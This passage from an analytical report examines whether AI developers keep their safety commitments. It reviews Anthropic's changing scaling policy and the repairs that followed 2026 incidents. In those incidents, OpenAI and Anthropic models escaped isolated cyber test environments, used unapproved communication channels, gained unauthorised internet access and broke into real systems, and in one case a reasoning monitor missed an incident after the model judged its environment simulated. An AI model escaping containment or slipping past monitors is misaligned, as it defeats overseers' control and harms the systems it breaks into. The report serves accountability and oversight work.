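The other reading is that goals a company can change at will don't bind it. The blogger thezvi calls the scaling policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects the developer to change a risk threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

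Anthropic's earlier behaviour gives this second reading some support. In October 2024 it disclosed four small failures to follow its policy, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. It judged the risk from them minimal. For one, it began tracking the gaps in its testing, but for the other three it changed or clarified the policy, in one case by doubling the interval between tests.

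In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released a model with third-level safeguards in May 2025 without a public definition of the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Because the revision came before the release, Anthropic did not break the policy then in force, but anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise got less than they expected.

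In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This may be true, but the risk that competitors would do so already existed when Anthropic made the pledge.

Both readings are partly right. The Roadmap seems to help Anthropic organise its work, and the best evidence is the security projects. It has not yet been shown to make the company do anything it would rather avoid, since the log lists no release that Anthropic delayed because a goal was unfinished.

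### Promises by other developers

The clearest commitment to check across companies is their promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Two-thirds of the companies that Stelling and colleagues covered had done so, but many of the frameworks scored low, so a published framework guarantees little.

The record on documents about particular models is also mixed. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it published the first in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6.

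Anthropic also publishes an account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. It organizes the account by subject because the pledges overlap. This makes the account shorter, but it also makes it harder to check whether Anthropic has kept each promise in a particular pledge.

### OpenAI's repairs

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a cyber security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had missed a warning from late May, when an internal team saw agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

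Staff then blocked the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that agents were back on the internet early the next day. The repair worked against the old method, but nobody had established that the agents couldn't find another. Marsh's tester needs to try only two passwords, but a closure test for this kind of weakness has to let a capable model look for new routes.

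On 21 July OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report "in the coming weeks", and it published one 36 days later. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written in the meantime to ask for more details. The technical report's four-part action plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It lists many sensible measures but no individual owners or completion dates.

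| OpenAI's corrective action | Owner | Deadline | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut research systems' access to the internet | Not named | None | Under way |
| Monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble | Staff on call handle the alerts | None for full coverage | Running in frontier training and tests; expanding |
| Tool to halt tests across the company | Not named | None | In development |
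| Rules on who must respond and who can pause or restart work | To be decided | None | In development |

OpenAI sets time limits for responding to an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and it expects the teams on call for a severe alert to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. CyberScoop described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI was still building a way to stop tests when nobody responds. These limits would help in the next incident, but they don't commit OpenAI to finishing the repairs by any date.

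The last row of the table matters most for ownership. At the end of August, OpenAI had recognised that it still had to clarify who could decide to stop a dangerous test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

Outsiders mainly checked OpenAI's account of what went wrong. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings and helped identify improvements, while METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two research organisations published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. The plan does not mention an outside test of the finished repairs.

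OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but engineers already knew what that attack looked like, and the next one may look different.

### Anthropic's repairs

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Among leading developers, only OpenAI had revealed such a pause before (Nolan, 2026).

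By 31 August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen and had moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It had also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. It was still correcting faults in its test environments and planned to deploy an updated classifier "soon". Like OpenAI, it gave no completion dates.

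It did tie some repairs to an event, as the start-up rule for new chemical plants does. Certain high-risk training environments had to stay paused until someone reviewed them by hand.

Anthropic had tried something similar in April, when it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month. It asked the environments' owners to test and fix them, flagged more than 10% as faulty, and allowed those back only after repair. This is the clearest example in either company's account of owners having to make specific fixes before work could continue. It did not prevent all the incidents, because some faults escaped detection and Anthropic monitored outside tests much less closely.

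The need for outside verification soon became clearer, when preparing for METR's investigation exposed a mistake in Anthropic's own search. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR before the investigation started, it discovered transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

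In August, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether the three incidents were the only ones. In a second letter on 2 September, he complained that the company had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). He asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs, and by what date Anthropic would publish a full report.

Anthropic later published an assessment of the incidents that included tests of its repairs. The new blocking system reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed one of the three original incidents because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI's monitors also rely on models' reasoning, so OpenAI should check whether they have the same fault.

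METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The agreement covers what happened, so the investigation may not establish whether the repairs work. Neither company's account names an outsider who has retested a finished repair, so the developers' statements are the only evidence for the completed fixes. Both companies could ask METR or another evaluator to test whether a capable model can escape from the repaired environments, and publish the date and result of the test.
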